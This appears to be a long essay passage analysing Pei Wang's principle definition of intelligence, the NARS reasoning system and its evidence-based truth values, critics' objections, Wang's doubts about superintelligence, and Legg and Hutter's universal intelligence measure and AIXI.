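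For Wang, the opposite of intelligence is "having a constant and invariant ability", however many problems that ability solves. This is usually called instinct in animals and computation in computers. In his view, instinct is usually simpler and more efficient in a stable environment, and neither instinct nor intelligence is any use in a completely unpredictable one. Intelligence has the advantage only where things change, but not so quickly or radically that the past is no longer a guide.

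The obvious objection is that Wang's own program runs on an ordinary computer, and so follows algorithms. He replies that algorithms specify only the small steps. The system combines these steps anew for each problem, and its memory changes as it works, so it may approach the same problem differently the next time. It therefore has no fixed algorithm for that type of problem, although someone could write down afterwards what it did on one occasion.

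Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, thinks the contrast rests on too narrow an idea of algorithms. AI researchers have used heuristics from the beginning, and he defines a heuristic as an exact algorithm for one problem whose solution is "good enough" for another. A program can therefore follow a predetermined procedure without being designed to find a perfect solution. He also asks who ever claimed that a single algorithm must do everything. He sees AI as the study of how much of cognition is computable, and Wang's proposal as one way of finding out.

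Rapaport seems to be right that NARS does not depart from computation. Wang's formula for the principle definition treats a system's whole course of behaviour as a function of its whole experience, and a computer running NARS computes such a function, once we include its random choices. It also computes each small step. Wang's contrast applies only at the scale in between, where NARS may handle a request to plan a route differently on Monday and on Friday because of what happened on Wednesday. This still separates NARS from a pocket calculator, but the difference is in how each program uses its experience.

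### How NARS records what it knows

*Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity* describes NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, whose memory is a network of concepts. Its simplest beliefs link two concepts. For example, "robin → bird" means roughly that a robin is a type of bird. What "bird" means to the system is what it has learned about how that concept relates to others, not the set of all birds in the world.

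Truth also depends on experience. Each belief has two numbers between 0 and 1, which record how much evidence the system has for it. If w is the total amount of evidence and w⁺ is the part that supports the belief, then

frequency f = w⁺ / w

confidence c = w / (w + k)

where k is a constant amount of future evidence. Frequency is the share of the evidence that is positive. Confidence compares the evidence the system has now with what it will have after k more units arrive, so it indicates how easily new evidence could change the frequency.

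With k = 1, one observation gives a confidence of 0.5, nine give 0.9, and 99 give 0.99. Confidence never reaches 1, so the system treats everything it has learned about the world as open to revision. A belief with one positive case out of two and a belief with a thousand out of two thousand both have a frequency of 0.5, but their confidences are about 0.67 and 0.9995.

Wang says that these truth-values differ in principle from probabilities, partly because probability theory gives a statement a single number. That reason is not very strong, because someone using probability theory can also track the amount of evidence by storing a distribution over the unknown frequency. His better reason is that probabilities have to be consistent with one another, which a system can't ensure if it lacks the time to compare all its beliefs. NARS tolerates inconsistent beliefs and tries to reduce the inconsistency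 as it finds it.

### Deduction and revision

In the logic that Wang sets out in his book *Non-Axiomatic Logic* (2013), deduction multiplies the frequencies of the two premises to get the frequency of the conclusion. The confidence of the conclusion is the product of all four numbers:

f = f₁ × f₂

c = f₁ × f₂ × c₁ × c₂

Suppose the system's premises are that a robin is a bird, with frequency 1.0 and confidence 0.9, and that birds fly, with frequency and confidence both 0.9. It derives that robins fly, with frequency 1.0 × 0.9 = 0.9 and confidence 1.0 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. The conclusion is less certain than either premise. With k = 1, a confidence of 0.9 corresponds to nine units of evidence, and 0.729 to about 2.7.

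Confidence falls quickly as chains get longer. Adding the premise that things that fly can escape from cats (0.9, 0.9) yields the conclusion that robins can escape from cats, with a frequency of 0.81 and a confidence of only about 0.53. In a conventional logic, by contrast, a theorem derived in a hundred valid steps is as certain as the axioms.

NARS can also run deduction backwards. From "a robin is a bird" and "robins fly", it may infer that birds fly, which is induction. From "birds fly" and "robins fly", it may infer that a robin is a bird, which is abduction. Neither inference is valid in classical logic, but *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity* justifies both as ways of collecting evidence. Each step contributes only one piece of evidence, so with k = 1 it can't give a confidence above 0.5.

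The revision rule merges evidence from separate sources by adding it up:

f = (w₁⁺ + w₂⁺) / (w₁ + w₂)

c = (w₁ + w₂) / (w₁ + w₂ + k)

Suppose one observer reports a robin that flies and another reports one that doesn't. Each report alone has a confidence of 0.5, with a frequency of 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Merging them gives a frequency of 0.5, because the evidence is evenly split, and raises the confidence to about 0.67, because there is more evidence. In classical logic, any conclusion would follow from two contradictory premises.

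The rule can also correct a deduction. If the system receives data on nine new robins, all of which fly, it can merge this evidence with its earlier conclusion. The frequency rises from 0.9 to about 0.98 and the confidence from 0.729 to about 0.92.

These rules supply the standard that the one-sentence definition leaves out. They determine which conclusions an experience supports and how strongly, without mentioning robins, cats or any other subject. But the designer still has to choose k, because the idea of adaptation doesn't determine which value is right. If the designer chose k = 10, the two conflicting reports would yield a confidence of 2/12, or about 0.17, and the system would give much less weight to small samples.

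### Deciding what to think about

The logic determines what follows from two beliefs but not which two to consider. A system with a million beliefs can't try every pair, so NARS gives each concept, belief and task a priority. A task can be new information to absorb, a question to answer or a goal to achieve. According to *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity*, the program repeats the following cycle:

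1. Select a concept at random, with better odds for those of higher priority.
2. Select a task and a belief from within that concept in the same way. Because both involve the concept, they have something to do with each other.
3. Apply whichever rules fit the pair. This may solve the task at once, but more often it produces further tasks that help to solve it.
4. Adjust the priorities of the concept, the task and the belief according to how useful this step was.
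5. Add some of the new tasks to memory, report them to the user, or both.

Suppose someone asks whether robins can fly and the system has no stored answer. If the cycle pairs the question with the belief that a robin is a bird, it can produce a second question, whether birds can fly, which the system can answer from an existing belief. The answer will take longer if the cycle first pairs the question with beliefs about red breasts and garden worms, and it may never come if more urgent tasks keep arriving.

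Resource limits are therefore part of the principle from the start. Wang argues that attention, forgetting and association all result from this way of dividing time and memory, so nobody has to program them separately.

### The meta-level and the object-level

Wang's meta-level includes the rules and the cycle, along with the system's basic operations and the grammar of its internal language. The designers fix all of this except a few adjustable parameters. The object-level consists of the beliefs, goals and skills that the system acquires, all of which remain open to revision. Wang identifies the system's intelligence with the meta-level and regards the object-level as the result of using that intelligence.

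Two copies of NARS with identical rules might end up with few beliefs in common if one were given only chess problems and the other only recipes. They would be equally intelligent by Wang's definition, but their ranking by a capability definition would depend on how we weighted chess and cooking. The distinction also matters for superintelligence, because a system can keep adding object-level knowledge while its meta-level rules stay as its designers made them.

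Most machine learning also has two levels, but they are arranged differently. A learning algorithm produces a model from training data, and the model then performs the task. Wang objects that this makes learning a separate stage, and that such methods have trouble when data arrives piece by piece. Hendrycks and colleagues found a similar gap in GPT-5, which scored zero on storing new long-term memories. NARS has no separate learning stage, since each step of reasoning can change what the system knows.

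*Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity* acknowledges that the boundary between the meta-level and the object-level depends on the design, so what counts as meta-level learning in one system may be object-level learning in another. The claim that the meta-level stays the same is therefore about a particular design, and someone who wants to apply it to another system first has to find where that system's boundary lies.

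### Simon's and Russell's versions

Herbert Simon, the economist and AI pioneer, connected intelligence with limits before Wang did. He argued that people have bounded rationality, meaning that they make decisions without looking infinitely far ahead or weighing everything they value. Wang acknowledges Simon's influence but considers "insufficient" a stricter condition than "bounded". A system with limited abilities can avoid trouble by accepting only the tasks it can handle, as the payroll program does, but an open system can't restrict its tasks this way. Simon also used the idea mainly to explain human behaviour, and his own AI programs did not work in real time.

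Stuart Russell proposed bounded optimality, the capacity to produce the most successful behaviour possible with the available information and computing resources. The designer looks for the best program that a given machine can run. Wang objects that NARS can't just select a program from a given set, because it has to assemble its procedures from parts under unpredictable time pressure. He adds that the usual mathematics of computational complexity doesn't apply to processes that never repeat exactly.

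Russell's bounded optimality lets us compare how well different programs would do in the same environment on the same machine. Wang measures each system against its own past, which makes it much harder to say that one set of rules is better than another. In that respect, Russell's version is more useful for thinking about superintelligence, because it defines what a better thinker would be better at.

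### Objections to the definition

In a survey by Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis, 58.6% of 567 respondents agreed with Wang's definition. This is some evidence that it passes Carnap's test of similarity to common usage, though it doesn't show that a majority prefer it to its rivals, because a person can agree with several definitions. Some psychologists have also described intelligence in similar terms. Jean Piaget called it the most highly developed form of mental adaptation, and Douglas Medin and Brian Ross wrote of strategies for coping with too little information and too many possibilities. Wang thinks that psychologists seldom mention insufficient resources in their definitions because they mostly compare people with one another, and everybody is subject to the same limits.

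In 2020, the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published a set of commentaries on Wang's definition. Some, including those by Shane Legg and François Chollet, proposed rival principles, while others criticised the definition's wording or the cases it covers.

In *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, Stone (2020) questioned the exactness of Wang's definition. He found that readers need two and a half pages of explanation to learn what "insufficient knowledge and resources" means, and that "adapt to its environment" doesn't by itself imply anything about beliefs, actions or tasks. Wang's paper partly answers this by noting that even formal definitions need interpretation. Mathematicians have fully specified the axioms of probability, for example, but people still argue about how to apply them.

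Having to explain a term isn't a serious fault if the explanation is exact, but Wang's explanation of openness may not be. A spam filter is finite, works in real time and learns from its users' corrections. Wang would presumably exclude it because it can only sort mail. But he also allows an intelligent system to accept only tasks in a suitable form, and he doesn't specify how narrow that form can be before the system stops being open. This makes much software harder to classify under his definition than calculators or people.

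Stone also objected to using a narrow definition to dictate what counts as AI, because he thinks the field benefits from having many definitions. But Wang lets researchers choose their own definition as long as they make clear what they mean, so the two disagree mainly over whether the resulting projects belong in one field.

Rapaport complained that Wang defines only the "I" in AI and neglects the "A", even though philosophers have argued at length about whether something artificial can really be intelligent. Wang had set the matter aside because he considered the choice of words secondary to the concept. For superintelligence, Wang seems to be right, because the question is whether anything could think on a higher level than people do, and that question would be the same for an extraterrestrial.

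In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Crosby and Shevlin (2020) agree with Wang that intelligence is more than completing tasks, since a nematode worm thrives in a stable environment with very simple strategies. But they think his definition leaves out two types of intelligent system. A "Resilient Expert" has so much knowledge and so many back-up methods that it rarely meets a problem it isn't ready for. Bees, for example, navigate by landmarks, the sun, the polarisation of light and a running record of their own movements. A "Fragile Genius" does something very impressive but copes badly when its knowledge and resources are insufficient, like a composer who writes brilliant symphonies but can't reliably feed himself.

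Wang can answer part of this by appealing to the word "capacity". An expert who became resilient by learning had to adapt, and may still be able to adapt even if she seldom needs to. If the expertise was there from the start and never changes, he would call it instinct. Crosby and Shevlin anticipate another reply, that AIKR concerns a system's overall situation and the bee has only one skill. They say we can easily imagine an expert with plenty of knowledge and resources in every domain, and would still call it intelligent.

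This imaginary expert is close to what many people mean by superintelligence. A machine with fixed, ready-made solutions to nearly every problem people care about would be superintelligent by capability but have no intelligence by Wang's definition. Wang could accept that result, as he accepts that calculators have no intelligence, but it would depart much further from ordinary speech.

The composer is less of a problem. Nobody has a procedure for writing a great symphony, so he works with insufficient knowledge whenever he composes, and he presumably learned from his earlier pieces. He adapts well in music but badly in practical tasks such as cooking. Crosby and Shevlin remark that most of us are like him, since few people could find food or build a shelter without help. Such unevenness suggests that openness should be a matter of degree. Crosby and Shevlin propose adding some reference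 to capabilities, which they think would also be fairer to researchers in deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks learn by trial and error, because many of them are working towards systems that keep learning for as long as they run.

### What NARS has shown

A principle definition should also be fruitful, and Wang can reasonably claim that his has guided the design of a working program. The NARS project has been open source since 2008 and had published more than twenty releases by 2018. Wang reports that the program can model classical conditioning, in which an animal learns to associate one event with another. He also reports that it reproduces several biases that psychologists have found in human reasoning. He thinks any system that adapts with too little knowledge and time will have such biases, and that they look like errors only by the standards of classical logic and probability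 theory, which don't account for those limits.

*Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity* goes further and claims that NARS has preliminary forms of self-awareness, curiosity and emotion. Emotion in NARS begins with a comparison of two numbers, which rate how true a statement is and how desirable it is for the statement to be true. The closer the numbers are, the more "satisfied" the system is. The program does calculate this, but whether it amounts to emotion depends on the definition of emotion, which is also disputed, and the claim comes from the people who built the program.

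These results show that one set of rules can produce several kinds of behaviour that resemble ours, but NARS has not demonstrated broad competence at a human level. Wang and his co-authors wrote in 2018 that research on general intelligence was still far from its goal and had no widely accepted theory.

Wang's definition allows him to attribute the shortfall to a lack of experience. NARS starts with few skills and has to learn the rest, so it might perform poorly for the same reason as a child who has never been taught multiplication. But we believe that such a child is intelligent because children who go to school learn to multiply, read and draw maps. The corresponding evidence for NARS would be comparable progress in many subjects over a long and varied education. Large language models, whose developers did not start from Wang's principles, have come much closer to broad competence than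 NARS has.

Wang concedes that most people will doubt that intelligence has a definition of this kind until a system built on one is widely recognized as intelligent. His conclusion that an intelligent machine must remain comprehensible assumes that such a project will succeed, and nobody has built such a machine yet.

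## Why the principle definition leaves no room for superintelligence

Wang's conclusion that an intelligent machine must remain comprehensible rests on several premises, some much easier to doubt than others. His doubt that any machine could think on a much higher level than people do also requires a separate hypothesis about how far intelligence can go.

### The argument step by step

Wang doesn't number the steps of his argument, but his 2019 paper and *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity* together supply the following:

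1. Intelligence consists of general principles for turning experience into behaviour, not of the problems that a system can solve.
2. An artificial system is intelligent only if it follows roughly the same principles as the human mind.
3. People can't build such a system until they understand the principles well enough to put them into a computer.
4. The finished system keeps following those principles. Its beliefs and skills change, but its built-in rules stay largely the same.
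5. Anyone who understands the principles that a system follows understands in principle how it works, however much it can do.
6. An intelligent machine therefore remains comprehensible in principle, even after it outperforms its builders.
7. A superintelligence by mechanism would think by fundamentally different principles that people could not comprehend.
8. Therefore no intelligent machine is a superintelligence by mechanism.

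A quick argument for this conclusion is that if intelligence means following our principles, a machine that follows different ones isn't intelligent, and so isn't superintelligent. The argument is valid, but it only settles what to call the machine. Similarly, if a chess club admits only left-handed players, a right-handed player can't be the best in the club, however well she plays.

Steps 3 to 6 are more interesting because they give a reason to expect machines to stay within human understanding, but they could be false. Step 5 depends on what counts as understanding a system, which needs separate discussion. Wang's writings already give some reason to doubt steps 3 and 4.

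### Whether builders must understand what they build

People have often made things work before they knew why. Brewers used yeast for thousands of years before anyone knew it was alive. Someone might similarly generate many designs for a learning machine, test them all and keep the best.

*Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity* replies that this is usually unrealistic because of the time and memory it takes and the risks it brings. The paper notes that evolution improved the mechanisms of the mind by a similar process, but very slowly, and that a bad change usually kills the individual. This obstacle is practical and shrinks as computers get cheaper. Evolution also shows that a process can produce intelligence without anyone understanding the principles. Step 3 is therefore a claim about how people are likely to build intelligent machines, not a condition that every intelligent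 machine must meet.

Step 4 holds for NARS because its designers fixed nearly all of its built-in rules, but other designers might let a system change its own. Wang and his co-authors think many people are wrong to imagine that a machine becomes radically different once it can rewrite its source code. Programs in Lisp and Prolog have been able to write and modify programs for many years, and a program in another language can achieve the same effect by changing its data. For example, a chess program that looks up each piece's value in a table can change its style of play by editing the table.

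They are right that rewriting code is nothing special. But if data can function as code, a machine whose source code hasn't changed may still reason differently than it did when it left the laboratory. A person who studies statistics keeps the same brain mechanisms but learns to weigh evidence by methods she wasn't born with. A machine with fixed built-in rules could also acquire new methods of reasoning on top of them, and those methods might explain more of its conclusions than the built-in rules do.

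Wang and his co-authors expect that people or the systems themselves will still be able to improve AGI after it reaches the human level. They don't claim that the rules can never change, only that the improvements won't lead to a fundamentally different mechanism.

### Artificial gods

The principles of Wang's "artificial gods" are both fundamentally different from ours and completely beyond our comprehension. A machine could meet one of these conditions without the other.

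*Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012) is an exchange of letters between Wang and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied AGI safety. They disagreed about whether their conclusions should cover AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable explanation of its observations, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. This takes infinite computing power. Wang's definition requires an intelligent system to work with insufficient resources, so he denies that AIXI is intelligent.

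AIXI's principles differ from those of the human mind, but mathematicians understand them well, so by Wang's definitions it is neither an artificial intelligence nor an artificial god. Nobody can build AIXI itself, but other machines could also fit neither definition, with principles that differ from those of our minds but that we can still study. Wang's reason for not discussing artificial gods doesn't apply to such machines.

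People might also produce something they can't comprehend. If Wang is right, nobody could deliberately design an artificial god, because the designer would need to know its principles. But somebody who tried millions of designs might still end up with one. We could usefully discuss whether to run such a search, even though we couldn't usefully discuss what the artificial god would think.

### Measuring intelligence by the rate of learning

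Wang considers intelligence a matter of degree, whereas Step 2 treats it as something a machine either has or lacks. *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity* proposes a way to measure it. Let S(t) be a system's total problem-solving score at time t, assuming for the sake of argument that it can be calculated fairly. Most people would measure intelligence by S(t), but Wang and his co-authors prefer S′(t), the rate at which the score is rising. A pocket calculator may have a higher score than a newborn baby, but its rate is zero.

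They argue that IQ originally worked in a similar way. It was a child's mental age divided by her actual age, times 100. A ten-year-old who performs like an average twelve-year-old has an IQ of 120, because she has learned in ten years what usually takes twelve. This works for people because they start life with fairly similar abilities, but computers can start with any score. Wang adds in his 2022 report on measurement that we therefore can't use a computer's present score even to estimate how fast it learns, unless we also know its starting score.

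The comparison with IQ isn't exact, since the quotient gives an average rate since birth while S′(t) is the rate at one moment. Someone who learned quickly as a child and then stopped would have a high average rate but a current rate of zero.

Wang and his co-authors distinguish four types of growth, which they name after the colours of the lines on their graph:

- B-type (blue): the score is constant. Conventional programs belong here.
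- P-type (pink): the score rises towards an upper limit and levels off. They put most machine-learning algorithms in this group.
- G-type (green): the score rises at a steady rate without any limit. They include NARS and many other AGI projects.
- R-type (red): both the score and the rate of learning rise exponentially. They don't think anyone could actually build such a system, and include it only as a conceptual possibility.

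The table follows one invented system of each type, with time in years.

| Type | Score S(t) | Score at t = 5 | Rate at t = 5 | Score at t = 50 | Rate at t = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| P | 80(1 − e^(−t/5)) | 51 | 5.9 | 80 | almost 0 |
| G | 10 + 5t | 35 | 5 | 260 | 5 |
| R | 2e^(t/10) | 3.3 | 0.33 | 297 | 30 |

After five years, the conventional program is well ahead and the R-type system can do hardly anything. After fifty, the R-type system leads, and the conventional program is still ahead of the P-type. An employer choosing a system after five years would reasonably take the conventional program, although it will never learn anything.

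Wang and his co-authors rank the systems by learning ability, from lowest to highest, as basically B, P, G, R. In the example this order holds after fifty years but not after five, when the P-type system is learning fastest. It learns faster than the G-type until about t = 5.8, and the R-type doesn't learn faster than the G-type until about t = 32. If intelligence is the rate of learning at a given moment, the P-type is the most intelligent at t = 5, even though it will soon have almost nothing left to learn. Wang could define intelligence by the long-run rate instead, but then testing a young machine couldn't establish its intelligence, because two machines can learn at the same rate for years before one levels off.

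The types also depend on how we scale the score. If we take the natural logarithm of the R-type's score, we get ln 2 + t/10, which is a straight line. The machine is now G-type, although its abilities haven't changed. We know which scale to use for an ordinary quantity such as weight, but Wang allows that intelligence may have no natural unit. Without one, we can tell that a score is rising but not whether it is rising steadily or accelerating.

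### Faster learning with the same rules

A G-type system improves forever, which is hard to reconcile with Wang's requirement that an intelligent system be finite. A fixed memory can hold only a finite number of contents, so at least one of them must give the highest score the system can reach, and the system can't improve beyond that score. The limit may be so remote that it hardly matters in practice. Strictly speaking, though, a NARS that runs on the same computer forever is a P-type system, and it can be G-type only if somebody keeps adding memory.

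Adding hardware can also raise the rate of learning. Suppose we move the G-type system to a computer that is ten times as fast and supply it with books and data ten times as quickly. If it then learns ten times as much per year, its score becomes 10 + 50t and its rate rises from 5 to 50. The speedup would be smaller in farming, where the system would have to wait for crops to grow. Judged by S′(t), the system is now ten times as intelligent, but if its intelligence consists of its built-in rules, it is only as intelligent as before, because those rules haven't changed.

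Wang could resolve this by measuring learning per unit of computing instead of per year. That would fit his 2022 report, in which he counts more efficient use of time and memory as an increase in intelligence. But education would still be a problem. A child who learns to read can then learn history, cooking and chemistry much faster. Wang doesn't regard improvements from training as gains in intelligence, because they belong to the object level, but learning to read raises the rate at which the child's score goes up.

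Even exponential growth doesn't require new rules. Suppose a machine earns money in proportion to its score and its owner spends all of it on more hardware, so that the rate of learning is always a tenth of the score:

S′(t) = S(t) / 10

If the score starts at 2, this gives exactly the R-type curve in the table. The owner would eventually run out of electricity or customers, but until then the machine would meet the definition of an R-type system while following the rules its designers gave it. *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity* says that such a system would reach a point beyond which people couldn't understand how it works. That would be true if the growth came from ever stranger mechanisms, but it doesn't follow from the shape of the curve.

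Wang and his co-authors reject the R-type mainly for lack of evidence. In 2018 they replied to supporters of the singularity, who often point to exponential growth, that none of the examples concerned the capability of a single system that had improved itself. This is a fair reply to the claim that self-improvement has already produced such growth, but it doesn't rule out a machine whose capability grows very quickly because people keep buying it more computers.

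### The ceiling hypothesis

The rate of learning therefore sets no upper limit on intelligence. Wang and his co-authors separately hypothesize that a measurement of intelligence works like "a membership function of a fuzzy concept" and has an upper bound "not much higher than the human-level".

A fuzzy concept applies to things by degree, usually from 0 to 1. For example, a man of 1.60 metres might count as tall to degree 0, one of 1.80 metres to degree 0.5, and one of 2 metres to degree 1. A man of 2.20 metres is also tall to degree 1, since nobody can be more than fully tall. If "intelligent" works the same way and people already score, say, 0.9, no machine can score much higher.

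But the man of 2.20 metres is still taller than the man of 2 metres. Degrees of membership stop at 1 because the scale is defined that way, but height has no such limit. The hypothesis therefore rules out much better thinkers only if intelligence, unlike tallness, has no underlying quantity that continues past the top of the scale. Wang and his co-authors need a reason to think that no way of adapting to the world is much better than ours, and the comparison with fuzzy concepts doesn't provide one.

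People often infer that there are levels of intelligence above the human one because there are levels below it. Wang and his co-authors object that this confuses gains in knowledge and skill with gains in the mechanism of thought. A physics student who learns more than her teacher knows has not acquired a better type of mind. Their objection weakens the inference, because many examples of one mind overtaking another are probably of this kind and are not evidence of higher mechanisms. The difference between a mouse and a person is harder to explain this way, since no amount of schooling would teach a mouse physics.

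The lack of evidence for a better mechanism is also weak evidence against one. By Wang's own account, nobody has yet built a machine that matches the human mechanism, so we would not expect to have seen a machine with a better one, even if one is possible. Any stronger case for or against a ceiling has to come from outside his definition.

Muehlhauser had raised this issue six years earlier. He defined intelligence as the capacity to use resources efficiently to achieve goals, and AGI as a system that matches or exceeds people at this in virtually all domains. Wang had said that AGI in Muehlhauser's sense "will never be built". Muehlhauser asked why not, and whether humans were close to a natural ceiling on the ability to achieve goals. They then debated whether designers can fix a machine's goals, and Wang never answered the question about the ceiling in that exchange.

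The 2018 hypothesis is about the mechanism of thought, so it doesn't answer Muehlhauser's question about the ability to achieve goals, which is much closer to S(t). Wang and his co-authors think that S(t) can rise from any point if the system gets more knowledge, skills or computing power, so they would presumably have to say that people are nowhere near a ceiling on that ability.

### What Wang allows and what he doubts

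Wang and his co-authors call the singularity "an ill-conceived notion" because they think it rests on a mistaken conception of intelligence. They doubt superintelligence but don't rule it out. They expect AGI to have a mechanism on the same level as ours but a higher total score.

Despite the higher score, *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity* predicts that AGI won't do better than humans on every problem, usually because it lacks the right sensors, limbs or experience. For example, a machine that can't smell will probably judge perfume poorly. Such a system falls short of Good's definition of superintelligence but could satisfy Bostrom's, which allows a few exceptions. Engineers can also supply sensors and experience, so these weaknesses are better seen as limits of particular machines than as permanent limits on AGI.

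By 2022 Wang had changed little of this. He relabelled the four types as computation, learning, adaptation and superintelligence, and described the last more loosely, as a system whose score and rate of learning both increase over time. He still considered it "only a theoretical" possibility that doesn't deserve analysis, because nobody can specify what such a system would be like except that it is superhuman and incomprehensible. He was more cautious about ordinary adaptive systems, writing that their rate of learning is only roughly constant, since a system's intelligence does change during its lifetime, but much less than its skills do.

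Wang doesn't repeat the ceiling hypothesis in the 2022 report, but he doesn't retract it either, and he had no particular need for it in a report about testing. His university homepage, *Dr. Pei Wang*, lists a new book in Chinese, *Intelligence Theory: The Logic of Adaptation*, and the title suggests that he still identifies intelligence with adaptation.

For practical use, the report proposes a different type of IQ, the percentage of comparable systems that a given system outranks. This number also has a ceiling. A machine would score close to 100 whether it was slightly or vastly more intelligent than every other system, so we couldn't use the score to identify a superintelligence.

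More revealing is what Wang thinks would make one version of NARS more intelligent than another, other things being equal:

- a richer internal language, in which it can express more
- more rules of inference
- more channels for sensing the world and acting on it
- more efficient use of time and memory.

He adds that these comparisons often won't produce a complete ranking. One version may adapt better in some environments and another in others. He would then say they have different "personalities" and roughly the same intelligence. He also thinks comparing NARS with people is more like comparing two versions of NARS than like comparing NARS with most other AI systems.

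If that is right, we can apply the same list to ourselves, and nothing on it has an obvious limit at the human level. Engineers could give a machine infrared vision, a language that expresses distinctions ours can't, and a memory that retrieves what it needs with less effort. Such a machine would be more intelligent than people by Wang's own criteria, though it would still be adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources, as we do. It would follow familiar principles and its builders could explain each improvement, so it wouldn't be an artificial god.

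## Definitions that state a principle and still allow higher degrees

A NARS with better senses, memory and language could rank above us while following the same principles as we do. Some definitions allow for this by describing intelligence as one general principle, much as Wang's does, and specifying what it means to follow the principle better or worse. By these definitions, a superintelligence would follow the principle much better than people do, without any new law of thought. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter worked out one such definition, and François Chollet, who created the Keras software for neural networks, worked out another.

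### The universal intelligence measure

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) reduced well-known informal definitions from experts on human intelligence to the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They wanted a definition that would cover people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots, so they couldn't tie it to particular senses or hardware.

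To make the sentence exact, they describe an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. Like a dog's treat, the reward lets the agent discover the goal without understanding instructions. In one of their examples, the agent guesses the number of heads in a toss of two coins and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

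An agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

where

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything the agent has perceived and done so far
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next perception, given the same history
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer can calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1
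- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ
- K(μ) is the complexity of μ, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of μ, which halves with every extra bit
- Υ (upsilon) is the weighted total.

K is known as Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. Most long random strings have high complexity because printing one takes a program about as long as the string itself.

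Suppose that E contained only two environments, with complexities of 2 and 5. Their weights would be 2⁻² = 0.25 and 2⁻⁵ = 0.03125.

| Agent | Expected reward in the simple environment | Expected reward in the complex environment | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 + 0.0125 = 0.2125 |
| Specialist | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.025 + 0.03125 = 0.05625 |
| Perfect agent | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.25 + 0.03125 = 0.28125 |

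The specialist does as well as possible in the complex environment, but its total score is only about a quarter of the generalist's because the simple environment counts eight times as much. Legg and Hutter give Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, a very low score for the same reason. *Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on Artificial Superintelligence*, a forum post, points out that under this definition nobody can call a narrow agent superintelligent, however good it is at its one task.

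An environment can be complex without being difficult. It could have an enormously rich structure and still give the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so an agent that did nothing would succeed in it.

The measure looks a lot like a capability definition. It scores an agent by its results on a set of problems, all weighted by one formula, and places no limits on how the agent works inside. It also belongs in this section because a single rule of behaviour earns the highest possible score. Wang's 2019 paper lists Hutter alongside Simon and Russell among those who look for general principles of intelligence.

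### Better agents without new laws

Legg and Hutter rank a series of simple agents to show that the measure gives sensible results. The lowest-ranked agent, apart from those that try to do badly, acts at random. A slightly better one keeps a table of which action has worked best after each observation. It takes that action nine times out of ten and otherwise picks at random. This agent is not very clever, but it outranks Deep Blue because it exploits simple regularities in many environments.

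An agent whose table leaves out its own past actions fails in an environment that rewards it only for doing something different from last time. If it records its last two actions and perceptions, it can learn to alternate.

Both agents get stuck at the bottom of a playground slide. Resting there gives a small reward every turn, while climbing gives none until the agent slides down on the next turn. With Legg and Hutter's rewards, resting for the first two turns gives a total of about 0.05, and climbing and then sliding gives 0.25. An agent that looks only one turn ahead will rest, except when it climbs by chance, but one that adds up the next two rewards will climb.

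Adding more memory and foresight would usually raise an agent's score further. These additions require no new principle, since every agent after the random one uses its past experience to choose actions that should bring reward. Legg and Hutter don't know how high a person would rank. People should do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain specialises in processing input from the human senses, and Legg and Hutter wonder whether people would score much higher than some existing learning algorithms.

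### AIXI

Hutter's AIXI is the agent at the top of the ranking. Its rule fits on one line:

AIXI = the agent π for which Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ) is largest

To follow this rule, AIXI has to do three things on every turn:

1. It starts from the weights 2^(−K(μ)) and multiplies each by the probability that the environment in question gave to everything AIXI has perceived so far.
2. It works out all the ways in which its future actions and perceptions could unfold.
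3. It takes the action with the highest expected total reward, using the updated weights.

Evidence can outweigh AIXI's initial weighting towards simple environments. In the example with two environments, AIXI initially gives the simple one eight times the weight of the complex one. Suppose it then observes something that had a probability of 0.1 in the simple environment and 0.9 in the complex one. The weights become 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 for the simple environment and 0.03125 × 0.9 ≈ 0.028 for the complex one, so the probability of the complex environment rises from 11% to about 53%.

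No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Even if one could, going through all the possible futures would take far too long. AIXI is therefore a maximum that physical agents can at best approach. Yet we can completely understand the rule that defines it, so an intelligence evidently doesn't have to be close to the human level to be comprehensible in principle.

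### Whether unlimited resources disqualify it

Wang objects to AIXI's unlimited time and memory. AIXI meets the knowledge part of his assumption of insufficient knowledge and resources, since it has to find out which environment it is in. But it never has to ignore a possibility, so an engineer can't use its rule to decide what to leave out of a machine that has to answer in a second. For Wang, such decisions are a large part of what intelligence is.

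Legg and Hutter can reply that they are offering a definition, not a design. They compare it with the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which requires that the sequence contain no significant regularity. Nobody can check for every regularity, but the definition specifies what to check for, and people can check for many. The measure also applies to agents with limited resources. It can rank NARS, or a person pressing keys, by what they do, and removing AIXI from the top wouldn't change the order of the rest.

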